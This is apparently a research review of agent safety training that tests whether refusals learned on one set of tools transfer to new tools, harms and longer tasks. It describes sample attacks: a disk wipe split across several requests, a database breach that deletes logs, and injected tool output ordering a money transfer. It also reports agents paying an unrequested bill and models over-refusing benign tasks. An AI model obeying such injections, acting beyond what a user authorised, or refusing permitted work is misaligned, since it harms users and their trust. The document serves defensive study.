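| Search the web | Brave search | Find three popular essays on home brewing | Find three popular essays on home brewing |
| Manage files | File editor | Save them and reword them so that nobody recognises the source | Save the titles, authors and links |
| Create a post | Social media account | Publish them as my own work | Publish the list as recommended reading |

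Once both requests pass the filters, the training target for the harmful request is Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal, and the target for the benign one is the record of Mistral Large carrying out the task with the simulated tools. Zhang and colleagues discard the example if either model gives the wrong kind of answer. The finished dataset has 18,749 examples, including 4,010 from two existing tool-use collections.

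The same chain can be filled with different tools, but with less variety than one might expect from the formula M^N. There are 86 tools for 42 capabilities, or about two per capability, though web search has four. The plagiarism chain includes web search, so if its other two steps have two tools each, it has 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions.

The harmful and the benign request come with the same schemas, so the model has to decide whether to refuse based on what the user asks for. Its refusals will therefore probably carry over to new tools, but it may not learn much about what the tools do.

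One harmful instruction that Zhang and colleagues print is less clear-cut. The user asks the model to search for "exploit code", clone the top result, make its main script executable and upload it to a remote server. Only the words "exploit code" suggest harm, and a professional security tester might ask for the same thing. Training on examples like this could make a model more likely to refuse requests that combine certain tools.

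### Results on AgentHarm

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three small models and tested them on AgentHarm's 176 harmful tasks and 176 benign counterparts. A model's task score is the average share of the grading criteria it met.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused, before → after | Benign tasks refused, before → after | Benign task score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.0% → 79.5% | 0.0% → 2.8% | 69.1% → 63.3% |
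| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.6% → 85.8% | 0.0% → 5.7% | 53.4% → 64.2% |
| Functionary Small v3.2 | 52.8% → 88.6% | 0.6% → 12.5% | 45.9% → 53.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (not trained on the data) | 86.4% | 15.9% | 68.6% |

These are large gains, and general reluctance doesn't explain them, since the models still attempted at least 87% of the benign tasks. The refusal examples seem to be responsible. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen without them, it did almost as much harm as before training. Instructing the original models to refuse harmful requests raised refusal rates much less than training did, to only 0.6% for Ministral, 44.3% for Qwen and 61.4% for Functionary.

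The figures are less certain than 176 tasks would suggest, because the tasks come from 44 scenarios, each worded four ways (*Who Tests the Testers?*, 2026). Ministral's 79.5% has a margin of error of about 6 points if the wordings count as independent tests, and about 12 if a model always responds the same way to all four. Zhang and colleagues also chose their ratio of harmful to benign examples after pilot experiments, but didn't name the test they used. If it was AgentHarm, the results will be somewhat too favorable.

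AgentHarm also makes the harmful request the first thing a model receives, which is when models tend to be less safe. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (Sun, Liu and Weng, 2026) tested seven models by giving them up to 20 ordinary tool tasks before a harmful one. Llama 3.1 8B avoided harmful actions in 5.7% of cases with no earlier tasks, 38.8% after one and 57.8% after 20. On AgentHarm, starting with ordinary tasks improved safety by 23 points on average, without any training. AgentAlign's gain may therefore be smaller in the middle of a working session. A fair comparison between seen and unseen tools also has to put the harmful request at the same point in the conversation.

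### Do the trained models copy Claude?

The three models started 53 points apart and finished within 10 points of each other, close to the 86.4% of Haiku, the model that wrote their refusals. They seem to have copied Haiku, but only the part of its judgement that the training data contained. Zhang and colleagues dropped every example in which Haiku complied with a request labelled harmful, so the data didn't include its lapses. It didn't include Haiku's excessive refusals either, because the benign answers came mostly from Mistral Large. Haiku refused 15.9% of AgentHarm's benign tasks, more than any of the models trained on its refusals.

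The line between harmful and benign therefore comes mainly from the labels, but a harmful request becomes a refusal example only if Haiku refuses it. The data contains no refusals of harmful requests that Haiku would accept, so a trained model has to generalise beyond Haiku, its teacher, to refuse them.

Similar totals don't show that the models refused the same tasks. Two models that each refuse 86% of tasks at random will agree on about 76% of them (0.86² + 0.14²). Agreement would have to be well above 76% to show copying, and Zhang and colleagues do not report task-by-task agreement. Even high agreement could occur just because some AgentHarm tasks are hard for any model to recognise as harmful.

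### How new are AgentHarm's tools?

Andriushchenko and colleagues built AgentHarm's tools independently of AgentAlign, so this is a cross-benchmark test. Zhang and colleagues don't count how many of AgentHarm's tools resemble AgentAlign's, but two tasks in their paper give some idea of the overlap.

In one example, the agent attacks a website by flooding it with traffic. It searches for a script, downloads it, installs the software it needs and runs the script. AgentAlign's training data covers most of these functions under other names, because it includes capabilities for web search, package management and running commands.

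In the other example, the user wants the agent to break into an exposed database, copy all the user records and leave no traces. The agent has tools for listing public databases, extracting their contents and deleting access logs. None of the 42 capabilities is specifically for reading databases or deleting logs, although a general command-line tool could do both. Before training, Ministral carried out the whole task. Afterwards it refused, explained that unauthorised access is illegal and suggested how to report the vulnerability.

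The second case may not show transfer to unfamiliar tools. The user explicitly tells the agent to exploit a vulnerability and leave no traces, so a model could refuse without reading any of the tool schemas. Because AgentHarm's tasks are openly malicious by design, they measure refusal well but don't reliably show whether a model understands what an unfamiliar tool would do.

The harms are mostly familiar too. Six of AgentHarm's 11 categories have close counterparts in AgentAlign's taxonomy: fraud, cybercrime, self-harm, copyright, drugs and disinformation. Hate and harassment overlap with AgentAlign's entries on discrimination, cyberstalking and doxing (publishing someone's private details). Sexual content, violence and terrorism have no obvious counterpart, although AgentAlign's entry on weapon trading is related to the last two. AgentHarm's public test set covers only eight of the 11 categories.

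The result therefore covers mostly familiar harms with a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar tools, and it doesn't give us a generalisation gap. Zhang and colleagues report no refusal rate for new requests with their own tools, so there is no R(seen tools) to compare with. If half of AgentHarm's tasks used familiar kinds of tool, Ministral's 79.5% could mean 79.5% on both halves, or 95% on the familiar half and 64% on the other.

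A second test, on ToolSword's 55 malicious queries, adds little evidence. Ministral's refusal rate rose from 58.2% to 100%, but Qwen and Functionary had already refused 96.4% and 90.9% of the queries, and after training they refused only one and four more, respectively. Zhang and colleagues note that most of these queries ask for harmful information, which ordinary safety training already covers. Before training, Ministral refused more than half of them but none of AgentHarm's tasks.

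### Training on file tasks, testing in eight other domains

Researchers who study tool skill already separate seen from unseen tools. *Toolcompass* (2026), for example, defines them as two sets with no tool in common, and *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026) checks benign tool use on four tool families absent from training. Both papers examine whether a model can use a new tool, but neither tests whether it refuses to misuse one.

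For refusals, the closest example is ReDiR, a safeguard that Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained only on file-system tasks in *Reassembling Distributed Risk*. It deals with attacks that spread a harmful goal over several requests. To wipe a disk, for instance, the user asks for one function that returns the first half of the command, asks for another that returns the second half, and then asks the agent to join the two and run the result.

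ReDiR leaves the agent's own weights unchanged. Before each action, an encoder (the same model with a small trained add-on) reads the history c and condenses it into eight vectors, Z. The software appends these to X, the numerical form of the history that the model normally receives, and the agent generates its next output y from both:

p(y | c) = f([X; Z])

Dai and colleagues used the model's own refusals as training targets. They showed the model each harmful goal in one piece, kept an answer in which it declined and ended the task, and trained the encoder to produce that answer when the goal was spread over several requests. A second term in the loss penalises changes to the model's output on benign tasks. Like SafeKeep, the method gets a model to apply, in harder cases, a judgement it can already make when the harm is easier to see.

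The training used 55 of the 70 file-system tasks in the MT-AgentRisk benchmark. The benchmark's other eight domains, including a command-line terminal, a database, GitLab and an online shop, supplied 295 test tasks and no training data. The table shows the share of harmful tasks that the agent deliberately ended before any harm was done, which is close to a refusal rate.

| Model | File tasks, before → after | Eight other domains, before → after | Gap after training (points) |
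|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 20.0% → 82.9% | 39.7% → 92.5% | −9.6 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 15.7% → 100.0% | 38.3% → 98.3% | 1.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 18.6% → 70.0% | 31.2% → 85.8% | −15.8 |

Two of the three gaps are negative, partly because the other domains were easier from the start. A fairer comparison is the share of the agent's original failures that the safeguard corrected. That share was 79% on file tasks and 88% in other domains for Qwen, 100% and 97% for Ministral, and 63% and 79% for Gemma. This comparison also shows no sign of a loss on unfamiliar tools, even though the file column includes the 55 tasks used in training.

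This is the best evidence so far that learned refusals can transfer from one set of tools to another, but it falls short of a held-out-tool test. Dai and colleagues didn't train a comparison version on, say, database tasks, so we can't tell how much better a safeguard trained on those tools would have done. The benchmark also uses the same two formats for spreading a goal over several requests, and the encoder may have learned to recognise these. The agent always declines through the same "finish" action, so it never has to express a refusal in terms of the new tools. This isn't a flaw in the method, since ordinary refusals are also much the same whatever the tool, and that similarity may be one reason they transfer.

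The number of harmful tasks that succeeded depended heavily on which model wrote the refusals. When Qwen3.5 9B was given refusals it had written itself, none of 30 harmful tasks succeeded. One succeeded with refusals from a larger Qwen model, four with refusals from DeepSeek V4 Flash and 11 with refusals from Kimi K2.5. Dai and colleagues suggest that a model is easier to steer towards answers it would naturally give. If this also holds for ordinary fine-tuning, AgentAlign might have done better with refusals in each model's own words. It may not hold, because a frozen model's behaviour is harder to change than that of a model whose weights can be updated.

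In a small test, this safety did not come with needless refusals. ReDiR refused none of 50 benign tasks, 30 of which came from three unfamiliar domains, though zero out of 30 is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 10%. MAGE, another safeguard adapted to the same 55 file tasks, refused none of 20 benign file tasks but five of the 30 from the unfamiliar domains. These samples are too small to support a firm conclusion, but MAGE's results resemble those of the invented model D, which refuses more often when the tools look unfamiliar.

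### When the danger lies in the tool

In all of these tests, the user wants something harmful, and the evidence is in the conversation. A model also has to be careful when the request is acceptable but the tool can do something irreversible. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, tested whether this caution transfers. They trained the model to propose irreversible actions and wait for the user to confirm before taking them. This is different from refusing, but their design is close to a held-out-tool test.

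One study fine-tuned small models on a mix of public tool-use data and office tasks with 18 tools, such as calendar and email tools. The test used an online shop with 17 tools, none of which shared a name or an argument with the office tools. In both settings, the system prompt included an instruction to confirm before any irreversible action.

In the office, Qwen3 4B made 94 unconfirmed irreversible calls in 498 tasks before training and almost none afterwards. But in the shop, its unconfirmed payments, cancellations and refunds rose from seven in 547 tasks before training to 24 afterwards.

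| Training of Qwen3 4B | Unconfirmed irreversible calls in the shop | Shop tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 74.4% |
| Standard mix | 24 | 82.6% |
| Standard mix, with tool effects described and some tools renamed | 19 | 83.9% |
| Standard mix, plus declining when the needed tool is missing | 42 | 77.9% |
| Standard mix, plus declining when the available tools don't fit | 64 | 73.9% |

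The model's skill with tools carried over to the shop, but it became less cautious there than it had been before training. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the model had learned to associate confirmation with the names of the office tools. To counter this, they added each tool's effect to its description ("destructive", for instance) and used alternative names in a third of the office examples. Unconfirmed calls fell only from 24 to 19, which could be chance. Either the renaming was too limited or names weren't the whole problem. The training examples also rewarded short, efficient solutions, which may have taught the model to skip questions it would once have asked.

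The last two rows concern capability refusals, in which a model declines because a tool is missing. Adding examples of these made one model less careful about irreversible actions in the shop, so learning one kind of refusal doesn't automatically help with another. Falcon3 3B still completed 98.4% of office tasks after the examples were added, but its calls per task in the shop fell from 6.2 to 0.01, an extreme form of model D's failure.

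The study covers one shop and models of at most 4 billion parameters, mostly with a single training run. Larger models may well do better. Still, the contrast with ReDiR and AgentAlign is what we would expect if training lets a model ignore the schema. Malicious requests sound much the same whichever tool the user wants to misuse, but a model can learn only from the schema that `place_order` charges the customer.

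### Changing only the name

The simplest held-out-tool test would keep a tool's function and give it a new name or description. No one seems to have published such a test of refusal training either. The closest experiment is by Pan and colleagues, who replaced the words in schemas with nonsense and found little change in the refusal signal, but their models had received no additional safety training.

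Research on tool skill gives a reason to test whether refusal training carries over to new tools. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) replaced the names of individual tools with meaningless ones, changing `calculate_distance_by_coords` to `Tool_a2fb`, for example. In a model that had 800 steps of supervised fine-tuning, this cut accuracy from about 82% to between 41% and 57%, depending on which of three tools was renamed. The fine-tuned model kept calling tools by their old names. The original model started at only about 29%, but it lost a smaller share of its accuracy. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards instead of examples to imitate, renaming reduced accuracy less, from 54% to between 44% and 50%.

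Fine-tuning can evidently tie a model's skill to particular tool names. Refusal may depend less on names, because a model has to copy a tool's name to call it but can refuse without mentioning it. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) has a design that could be adapted to test this. It runs the same 2,748 tasks with tools that have new names, no descriptions or reordered arguments, but it measures whether the agent succeeds, not whether it refuses. With harmful tasks, researchers would need to count refusals separately from failed calls, because a model that tries to delete a company's files but gets the tool's new name wrong hasn't refused, even though it does no damage.

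## Does it hold for new kinds of harm and for longer tasks?

The tests so far used new tools but mostly familiar harms, and most put the whole malicious request in a single message. Deployed models also face harms missing from their training data, tasks where the harm appears only after several ordinary steps, and accidents that happen without any malicious request.

Safety training seems to carry over well to new harms when the tools are familiar. In the one study that deliberately left some kinds of risk out of training, about nine tenths of the safety gain remained, although the test was small. The evidence on longer tasks is harder to interpret. Models kept refusing when their training data included tasks structured like those in the test, and mostly failed when it didn't. Refusal data is of little help when an agent goes beyond what the user asked for, because refusing the request is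 usually the wrong response.

### How SafeAgent builds its examples

In *SafeAgent*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) generate training data for ten kinds of risk, including privacy leaks, financial loss, data loss and physical injury. They split each risk into an outcome, a trigger and a scenario. The outcome is the irreversible harm, such as the loss of a user's files. The trigger is the action that causes it, such as a command that wipes the disk. The scenario is the user's request and the history of calls and outputs before the agent takes that action, which is the pair (x, h) from the first section.

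This split lets them start from an outcome and search for scenarios that lead to it. They pair a group of tools with a risk those tools could cause. For example, a terminal alone can lose data, while a terminal combined with Twitter can leak private files. GPT-4o then writes a normal, vague or malicious request that fits the pair.

Suppose the user asks the agent to post the contents of a file on Twitter. The agent first reads the file, and an evaluator (GPT-4o again) labels this action safe. Since no real file exists, a simulator generates its contents. One version of the simulator generates ordinary contents. Another is given the risk the scenario is meant to contain, and might generate a note in which the user reveals his salary and insults a colleague. If the agent posts the note, the evaluator labels the action unsafe and the loop stops. The request and everything that happened before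 the post become a risk scenario. If the agent does nothing unsafe, the loop ends after at most 15 steps.

The evaluator judges the action itself, whatever the simulator returns. A command to wipe the disk counts as unsafe even if the simulated computer denies permission.

A second loop finds a better action for each scenario. The agent tries an action, and if the evaluator rejects it, another model, the reflector, explains what was wrong. The agent then tries again with this advice, up to ten times. Zhou and colleagues report that more than 80% of actions were safe after five rounds. The first action to pass becomes the training target y in the loss from the first section, with the scenario as input.

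The method relies on models being better at judging whether an action is safe than at acting safely themselves. In one published case, GPT-4o obeyed a request to set a baby's room to 0°C when it was the agent, but recognised the danger when it was the evaluator. SafeKeep and ReDiR, described earlier, use the same difference.

Many of the safe actions are not refusals. A trained model may list a folder's contents before deleting anything from it, or check whether moving a file would overwrite another. It may also choose "Final Answer", which ends the task or hands a question back to the user. SafeAgent therefore tests whether caution in general, not just refusal, carries over to new harms.

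### Leaving out two kinds of risk

For training, Zhou and colleagues generated 500 requests and ran them through both loops. They tested four open-weight models on two sets of 50 scenarios each. One set, called SEDA, came entirely from their own pipeline, and the other adapted tasks from ToolEmu. The models acted safely in 12–36% of scenarios before training and 58–78% afterwards, depending on the model and the set.

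To test whether the training works for new kinds of harm, they sorted the ten kinds of risk into five pairs, such as financial loss and illegal activities. They left a pair out of the training data, then tested on scenarios with those risks. On average, these models scored about 28 points higher than models without this training. They scored 2.3 points lower on SEDA and 3.6 points lower on the ToolEmu set than models trained on all ten kinds. About nine tenths of the gain therefore carried over to the risks left out of training (28 / 30.3 on SEDA and 28.2 / 31.8 on ToolEmu).

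The gain itself is too large to be chance, but the small loss is much less certain. At a success rate of 70%, the 95% margin of error with 50 scenarios is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) ≈ 0.13,

or 13 points either way. A single left-out pair has only about ten scenarios if the five pairs are of similar size, which widens the margin to 28 points. Comparing two models adds further error. If their results were independent, the margin on the difference would be 18 points with 50 scenarios, and averaging four unrelated models would still leave 9. Testing the models on the same scenarios probably makes the comparison more precise than this, but a true loss of ten points, or about a third of the gain, would be hard to rule out.

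Repeating the same scenarios does little to narrow the margin of error. Llama 3.1 8B acted safely in 62% of SEDA scenarios on one attempt and in 56% on all five attempts. If the attempts were independent, each with a 62% chance of success, it would have passed all five only 9% of the time (0.62⁵). The model evidently behaves much the same way each time a scenario is repeated, so narrowing the margin would require more scenarios.

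The averages are also hard to reconcile with the main results, where models trained on all ten kinds of risk beat the untrained ones by about 45 points. The left-out test implies a difference of only 30 to 32 points. One possible reason is that the averages weight each pair equally even though some pairs have more scenarios. Zhou and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

### Were the harms and the tools really new?

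Some of the left-out harms were probably less new than their labels make them look. Financial loss, as Zhou and colleagues define it, includes disclosing financial information, which is also a privacy leak, and one of the ten categories is "miscellaneous". Different harms can also call for the same caution. A model that has learned to ask which of several notes to delete may also ask which of several payees to pay, even if its training data had no examples of financial loss. This generalisation is useful, but it is easier than recognising a harm when doing so takes new knowledge, as with a dangerous combination of medicines.

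The tools were mostly familiar. The paper lists 33 toolkits for SEDA, including Gmail, GitHub, a bank account and a smart lock, and Zhou and colleagues do not report withholding any of them from training. In the first section's table of email and invoicing tools, this test belongs in the top row, where the tool stays the same and the harm changes.

Leaving a type of harm out of the training data may still have removed some tools by accident. If most scenarios with the bank toolkit involve financial loss, leaving out financial loss also removes most of the training examples with banking tools. Some test scenarios could then have combined a new harm with a nearly new tool, which would make the result more impressive. Counting how often each toolkit appears in the reduced training data would show whether this happened.

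The same type of evaluator chose the training targets and scored the tests, so the models may have learned its preferences as well as safety. Its agreement with human judges was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51, compared with 0.63 between human judges. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5-chat as the judge on terminal tasks changed the scores of two trained models by only about 2 points. The results therefore don't depend on GPT-4o alone, although the two judges come from the same company and may share blind spots.

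A model could also score well by ending every task immediately, since the evaluator's instructions describe "Final Answer" as usually safe. In hand checks, the fully trained models completed more tasks than the untrained ones, so ending tasks early doesn't explain the main gains. Zhou and colleagues do not report the same check for the models trained with two risks left out.

### From simulated commands to real ones

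SafeAgent's training is entirely simulated, so the caution it teaches may not carry over to a real computer. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in a preprint that three annotators collected 50 terminal commands, tried them on real systems, and identified 32 cases with safety risks.

| Model | Safe before training | Safe after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 32 | 20 of 32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12 of 32 | 21 of 32 |
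| Qwen2.5 7B | 9 of 32 | 19 of 32 |
| GLM-4 9B | 15 of 32 | 23 of 32 |

The average gain was 29 points, smaller than the 45 points in simulation. With 32 cases, the margin of error on each score is about 16 points, but the effect is probably real because all four models improved. Since the test covers only the terminal, one of the toolkits from training, it is evidence about the move from invented to real situations but not about new tools.

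Zhou and colleagues also sorted their scenarios by the step at which the risk first appeared, and concluded that the trained models stay vigilant when it appears late. They have too little data to support that conclusion. Almost all the percentages they give fit groups of 4, 25, 18 and 3 scenarios, so the group with the latest risks seems to contain just three. Llama 8B was safe in 33% of that group and GLM in 100%, which would be one of the three scenarios for Llama and all three for GLM.

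### ToolAlign and ToolSafety

A comparison of two training sets gives better evidence on longer tasks. Chen and colleagues made the older set, ToolAlign (2024), by adapting requests from an existing tool-use dataset and from a collection of attempts to make chat models misbehave. According to Zhang and colleagues, its tools came from RapidAPI Hub and mostly retrieve data, so most of its requests ask for information. A model trained on it sees relatively few harmful requests to change or send something.

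Xie and colleagues designed ToolSafety partly in response. They note that ToolAlign starts with a harmful instruction and then looks for matching tools, whereas they start with a tool and write a harm that suits it. They also say that, for indirect harm, ToolAlign inserts harmful text into tool outputs whether or not the tool would plausibly return it. These descriptions come from researchers with competing datasets, but they concern how the datasets were built, which anyone can check in the data.

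The main addition in ToolSafety is a set of 4,311 multi-step examples, alongside 5,668 examples of direct harm and 4,311 of single-step indirect harm. Each multi-step example is built from an indirect-harm example. GPT-4o receives the original benign request and the tool, and writes a longer benign request with a trajectory of two to five calls, the last of which must use the original tool. Xie and colleagues then insert the harmful output from the original example and end with its refusal.

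In one example, a user who feels uninspired asks for a motivational article, then a practical tip, then a random quotation. The article and tip are harmless, but the quotation says that stupid people deserve to be left behind, so the model declines to pass it on and offers to fetch another.

In all of the multi-step examples, the harm arrives in a tool's output. None shows a malicious user pursuing a goal over several steps.

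### Refusal rates step by step

Xie and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on each dataset and compared how often the models refused. They tested single-step harm with ToolSword's malicious queries and harmful feedback, and longer tasks with a test they made from AgentHarm.

To make this test, the researchers first had a Llama model trained only on helpful data carry out multi-step tasks, and saved its calls and the tools' outputs. They then inserted harmful text from BeaverTails, a public dataset for safety research, into the second, third, fourth or fifth output. They gave every model the same saved calls and outputs, as if it had made the calls itself, and recorded whether it refused in its next response. This makes the comparison fair, because otherwise a model that is bad at calling tools might never reach the harmful output.

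The table shows the refusal rates. The last four columns give the position of the harmful output.

| Model and safety data | Direct harm, one step | Indirect harm, one step | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ToolAlign | 82% | 33% | 16% | 9% | 14% | 18% |
| Llama, ToolSafety | 95% | 93% | 71% | 72% | 90% | 89% |
| Qwen, ToolAlign | 98% | 56% | 34% | 26% | 45% | 50% |
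| Qwen, ToolSafety | 100% | 82% | 99% | 94% | 93% | 100% |

Across all the multi-step cases, the ToolAlign models refused 14% (Llama) and 36% (Qwen), while the ToolSafety models refused 77% (Llama) and 97% (Qwen). Without any safety data, both base models refused less than 2%.

Xie and colleagues emphasise that the ToolAlign models fall by 65 points or more between the first column and the multi-step test, although their figures give drops of 68 points for Llama and 62 for Qwen. They present this as a failure in longer tasks, and their graph of refusals by step uses the direct-harm rate as step 1. But step 1 comes from ToolSword and the later steps come from the modified AgentHarm, so the benchmark changes as well as the number of steps. The source of the harm also changes. They label the multi-step test as direct harm in one chart, but in the table with the same results they describe it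 as a test of whether models reject malicious tool output.

The second column is a better starting point, because the harm there also comes from a tool. From there, the ToolAlign models each drop about 20 points, from 33% to 14% and from 56% to 36%. With ToolSafety, Llama drops 16 points and Qwen gains 15. The benchmarks also differ, so these changes can't be attributed to task length alone. Most of the large drop already appears in single-step tasks when the harm is in the tool's output instead of the request.

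Refusals also don't become steadily rarer when the harmful output comes later. In three of the four rows, the models refused more often at the fourth and fifth outputs than at the second and third. There were probably fewer late cases, so the rise may be partly noise, but it doesn't support the idea that models become less safe with each ordinary step. Sun and colleagues' finding that a few ordinary tasks made models safer, described in the previous section, also counts against that idea.

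### Why the test resembles the training data

Each example in the ToolSafety training data has two to five tool calls, the last of which returns harmful output, and the right response is a refusal. The test uses new tasks and new harmful text, but the harmful output comes at one of the same positions in a series of calls, and the right response is again a refusal. The high refusal rates show that the training works for new examples of this kind of situation. They don't show that a model trained on short tasks can stay safe in long ones, because no model was given harmful output after, say, 20 calls.

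The evidence lacks a comparison with a model trained on ToolSafety without its multi-step examples. If that model also refused around 90% of the multi-step cases, the single-step examples would have been enough, and the result would count as generalisation to longer tasks. If it refused far fewer, the multi-step examples would explain the high refusal rate. The ToolAlign models can't replace this comparison because their dataset is also smaller, more repetitive and built around different tools. ToolSafety's larger variety of tools may explain part of its advantage, a possibility the next section examines.

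AgentHarm's original malicious tasks test whether the training works on longer tasks, because they usually need several tools, while ToolSafety's examples of direct harm are single-step. The training raised refusals on AgentHarm from 11% to 76% in Llama and from 18% to 87% in Qwen. After training, the rates were 19 and 13 points below the same models' refusal rates on ToolSword's malicious queries. Refusing longer harmful tasks therefore seems somewhat harder, but much of the training's effect carries over.

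Translating the AgentHarm requests into four other languages lowered the Llama model's refusal rate from 76% to between 68% and 72%, and a jailbreak prompt lowered it to 66%. These drops are about as large as the difference between the two benchmarks, so some of that difference could come from how the requests are worded.

In AgentHarm, though, the user states the harmful goal at the start, so a model can refuse after reading one message, however many steps the task would have taken. Harm is harder to detect when each step looks ordinary and only the combination is harmful. Dai and colleagues tested ReDiR on such tasks, but ToolSafety has no examples of them and its tests don't include any.

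### When a tool returns something harmful

The benefit of safety data with tools is clearest for indirect harm. On ToolSword's 55 harmful feedback cases, Llama refused none after ordinary tool-use training and Qwen refused one. Each model refused one case when safety rules were added to the prompt, and none when shown worked examples of safe behaviour. After training on ToolSafety, Llama refused 51 and Qwen 45.

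The prompts failed even though models often already have the judgement they need. SafeKeep put that judgement to use without any training, but general rules in the prompt evidently don't. This may be because the rules and examples mostly concern harmful requests, while here the request was fine and the model only had to relay what the tool returned.

Xie and colleagues also tested prompt injection, in which a tool's output contains an instruction to the model, such as an order to transfer money. The model does harm here by obeying the text rather than by repeating it, as it would with an abusive quotation. Only 224 of the 14,290 ToolSafety examples involve prompt injection, yet the Llama and Qwen models trained on the dataset refused 77% and 94% of these attacks. With ToolAlign, they refused 11% and 26%. Either a small number of examples is enough, or refusals of other harmful outputs carry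 over to injected instructions. Training on the dataset without the 224 examples would show which.

When a model encounters a prompt injection, it should ignore the planted instruction and finish the user's task rather than refuse. Suppose a user asks for a summary of her emails, and one of them contains an order to transfer money. If the model refuses, the money is safe, but she doesn't get her summary, and anyone who can email her can stop the assistant from working. The refusal rate doesn't distinguish between a model that obeyed the attacker and one that ignored the order and finished the summary, since neither refused. A fuller test would record whether the model carried out the planted instruction and whether it completed the user's task.

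Relaying harmful text can also be the right thing to do. ToolSafety trains a model not to read out a hateful passage it has extracted from an image. That suits most users, but a moderator deciding whether to remove the image needs to know what it contains.

### Harm that nobody requested

In some accidents, neither the user nor any tool introduces the harm. The agent simply does more than the user authorised.

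In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a user asks whether his bank account holds enough money to cover an electricity bill of $580.90. The agent finds a balance of $2,150.75 and could answer yes, but instead it searches for the electricity company and finds three possible payees. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then paid the bill to the first one on the list, and so did Llama 3.1 70B before safety training.

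Let A(x) be the set of actions that a request x authorises. Here A(x) includes looking up the balance but not making a payment. An action a is out of scope if a ∉ A(x), even when the request is harmless and no tool has returned anything suspicious. The function F(x, T, h) from the first section has only two outputs, execute or refuse. Refusing would be a mistake because nothing is wrong with checking a balance, so the model needs to check it without making a payment.

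Ordinary refusal data has no natural training response for this case. A refusal would teach the model to turn down balance checks, and a completed balance check would look like any other benign example, without the point at which the model should have stopped. SafeAgent can include that point, because its scenarios begin just before the unsafe action and its training responses can be any safer action.

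After SafeAgent training, Llama 70B did not pay the bill, but its reasoning shows that it still misunderstood the request. It wrote that it needed to select the right payee and confirm with the user before paying, then ended the task. It did not pay because it had learned to confirm payments, not because it recognized that the user had never asked for one. It also did not tell him that he had enough money.

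The ToolEmu test set measures unrequested harm more broadly, since none of its 50 scenarios contains a malicious instruction. The request is vague or leaves out something important in about two thirds of them, and is normal in the rest. Training raised the share of safe actions from 20–36% to 58–78%, depending on the model. Safety with familiar tools therefore improved greatly, but the models still acted unsafely in at least a fifth of the scenarios. The scores cover all kinds of accidents, with no separate figure for out-of-scope actions.

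The evaluator would miss some of those actions anyway. Under its instructions, reading and searching count as safe because users have permission to access all of their data. Privacy counts as violated only when the agent shares or publishes something. An agent that reads through a user's medical records while looking for a calendar entry would pass. A test of scope would have to compare each action, even one that does no visible damage, with what the user asked for.

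These results also don't show whether the caution would carry over to tools outside the training set. In Kovalenko and Redchych's experiment, caution learned with office tools did not carry over to an online shop. SafeAgent covers more kinds of tools, which may help, but a comparable test would have to exclude whole toolkits from the training data, as well as kinds of risk.

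## How much does the diversity of the training tools matter?

Models trained on ToolSafety, with its 2,441 tools, refuse much more often than models trained on ToolAlign. No published safety study seems to have varied the number of tools while keeping the amount of data the same, so it is unclear whether the variety of tools explains the difference. Researchers have made this comparison for skill at using tools, and more variety usually helped once there was enough data. Variety probably affects refusals less when a request is openly harmful, because the model can recognise the harm without reading the tool's schema.

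### What "diverse" can mean

Papers call a dataset diverse because it varies in any of four ways: tools, functions, schema styles or categories of harm. Suppose a developer has 100 refusals, all for one email tool and all about harassment. Writing 900 more of the same kind would add only examples. Including nine other email services would add tools but no new function, while including tools that issue refunds or delete files would also add functions. Rewriting the email schema with other names and argument orders would add schema styles, and writing requests for fraud would add a category of harm.

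Xie and colleagues count a service with several functions as one tool, so the 2,441 tools in ToolSafety contain 4,758 functions that a model can call. Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *ToolHazard* that a single ToolSafety prompt includes 3.39 tools on average, so a model trained on thousands of tools may still have seen only a handful at a time.

A model may represent two tools differently even when they do the same thing. *Toolcompass* reports that after a standard form of reinforcement learning, a model's internal representations of its tool calls were grouped mainly by application rather than by function. Such a model has learned little that transfers when a familiar function appears in an unfamiliar application.

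### Why more tools might help

The argument for variety is that it weakens the `send_email` shortcut, in which a model links a tool's name to refusal. If 5,000 refusals are spread over ten tools, training reinforces each link 500 times. If they are spread over 1,000 tools, training reinforces each link only five times, while examples from every tool still reinforce a rule about content, such as refusing threats. The model should therefore be more likely to learn the content rule instead of the shortcut.

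A tool's name alone doesn't indicate whether to refuse if the share of examples in which refusal is the right response is the same for every tool. Ten tools can meet this condition as well as 1,000. But if 1,000 tools appear only in refusals, their names still predict refusal perfectly within that set. Pairing harmful and benign requests, as AgentAlign does, addresses the shortcut of refusing by tool name more directly than adding tools does.

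More tools could still help after pairing. A model trained on ten balanced tools might learn a separate rule for each, such as checking emails for insults or payments for unfamiliar payees. None of these rules would apply to a door lock. With 1,000 tools, one general rule becomes much easier to learn than 1,000 specific ones.

ToolSafety's data could be used to check for the shortcut. Of its tools, 2,122 come from Glaive and ToolBench, two collections that also supplied benign training examples. The other 319 come from ToolAlpaca, which supplied no benign examples, so the model may have seen few benign uses of them. If the model declines benign tasks more often with those 319 tools, it has probably learned to associate their names with refusal. ToolSafety does not report this comparison.

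### What the ToolSafety comparison can show

ToolSafety differs from ToolAlign in more than its tools. It has about four times as many examples, includes multi-step ones, and has requests generated from tools instead of ready-made instructions. Its wording is also less repetitive. Any of these differences could raise refusals on its own. The comparison supports choosing ToolSafety over ToolAlign, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from ToolSafety's 2,441 tools.

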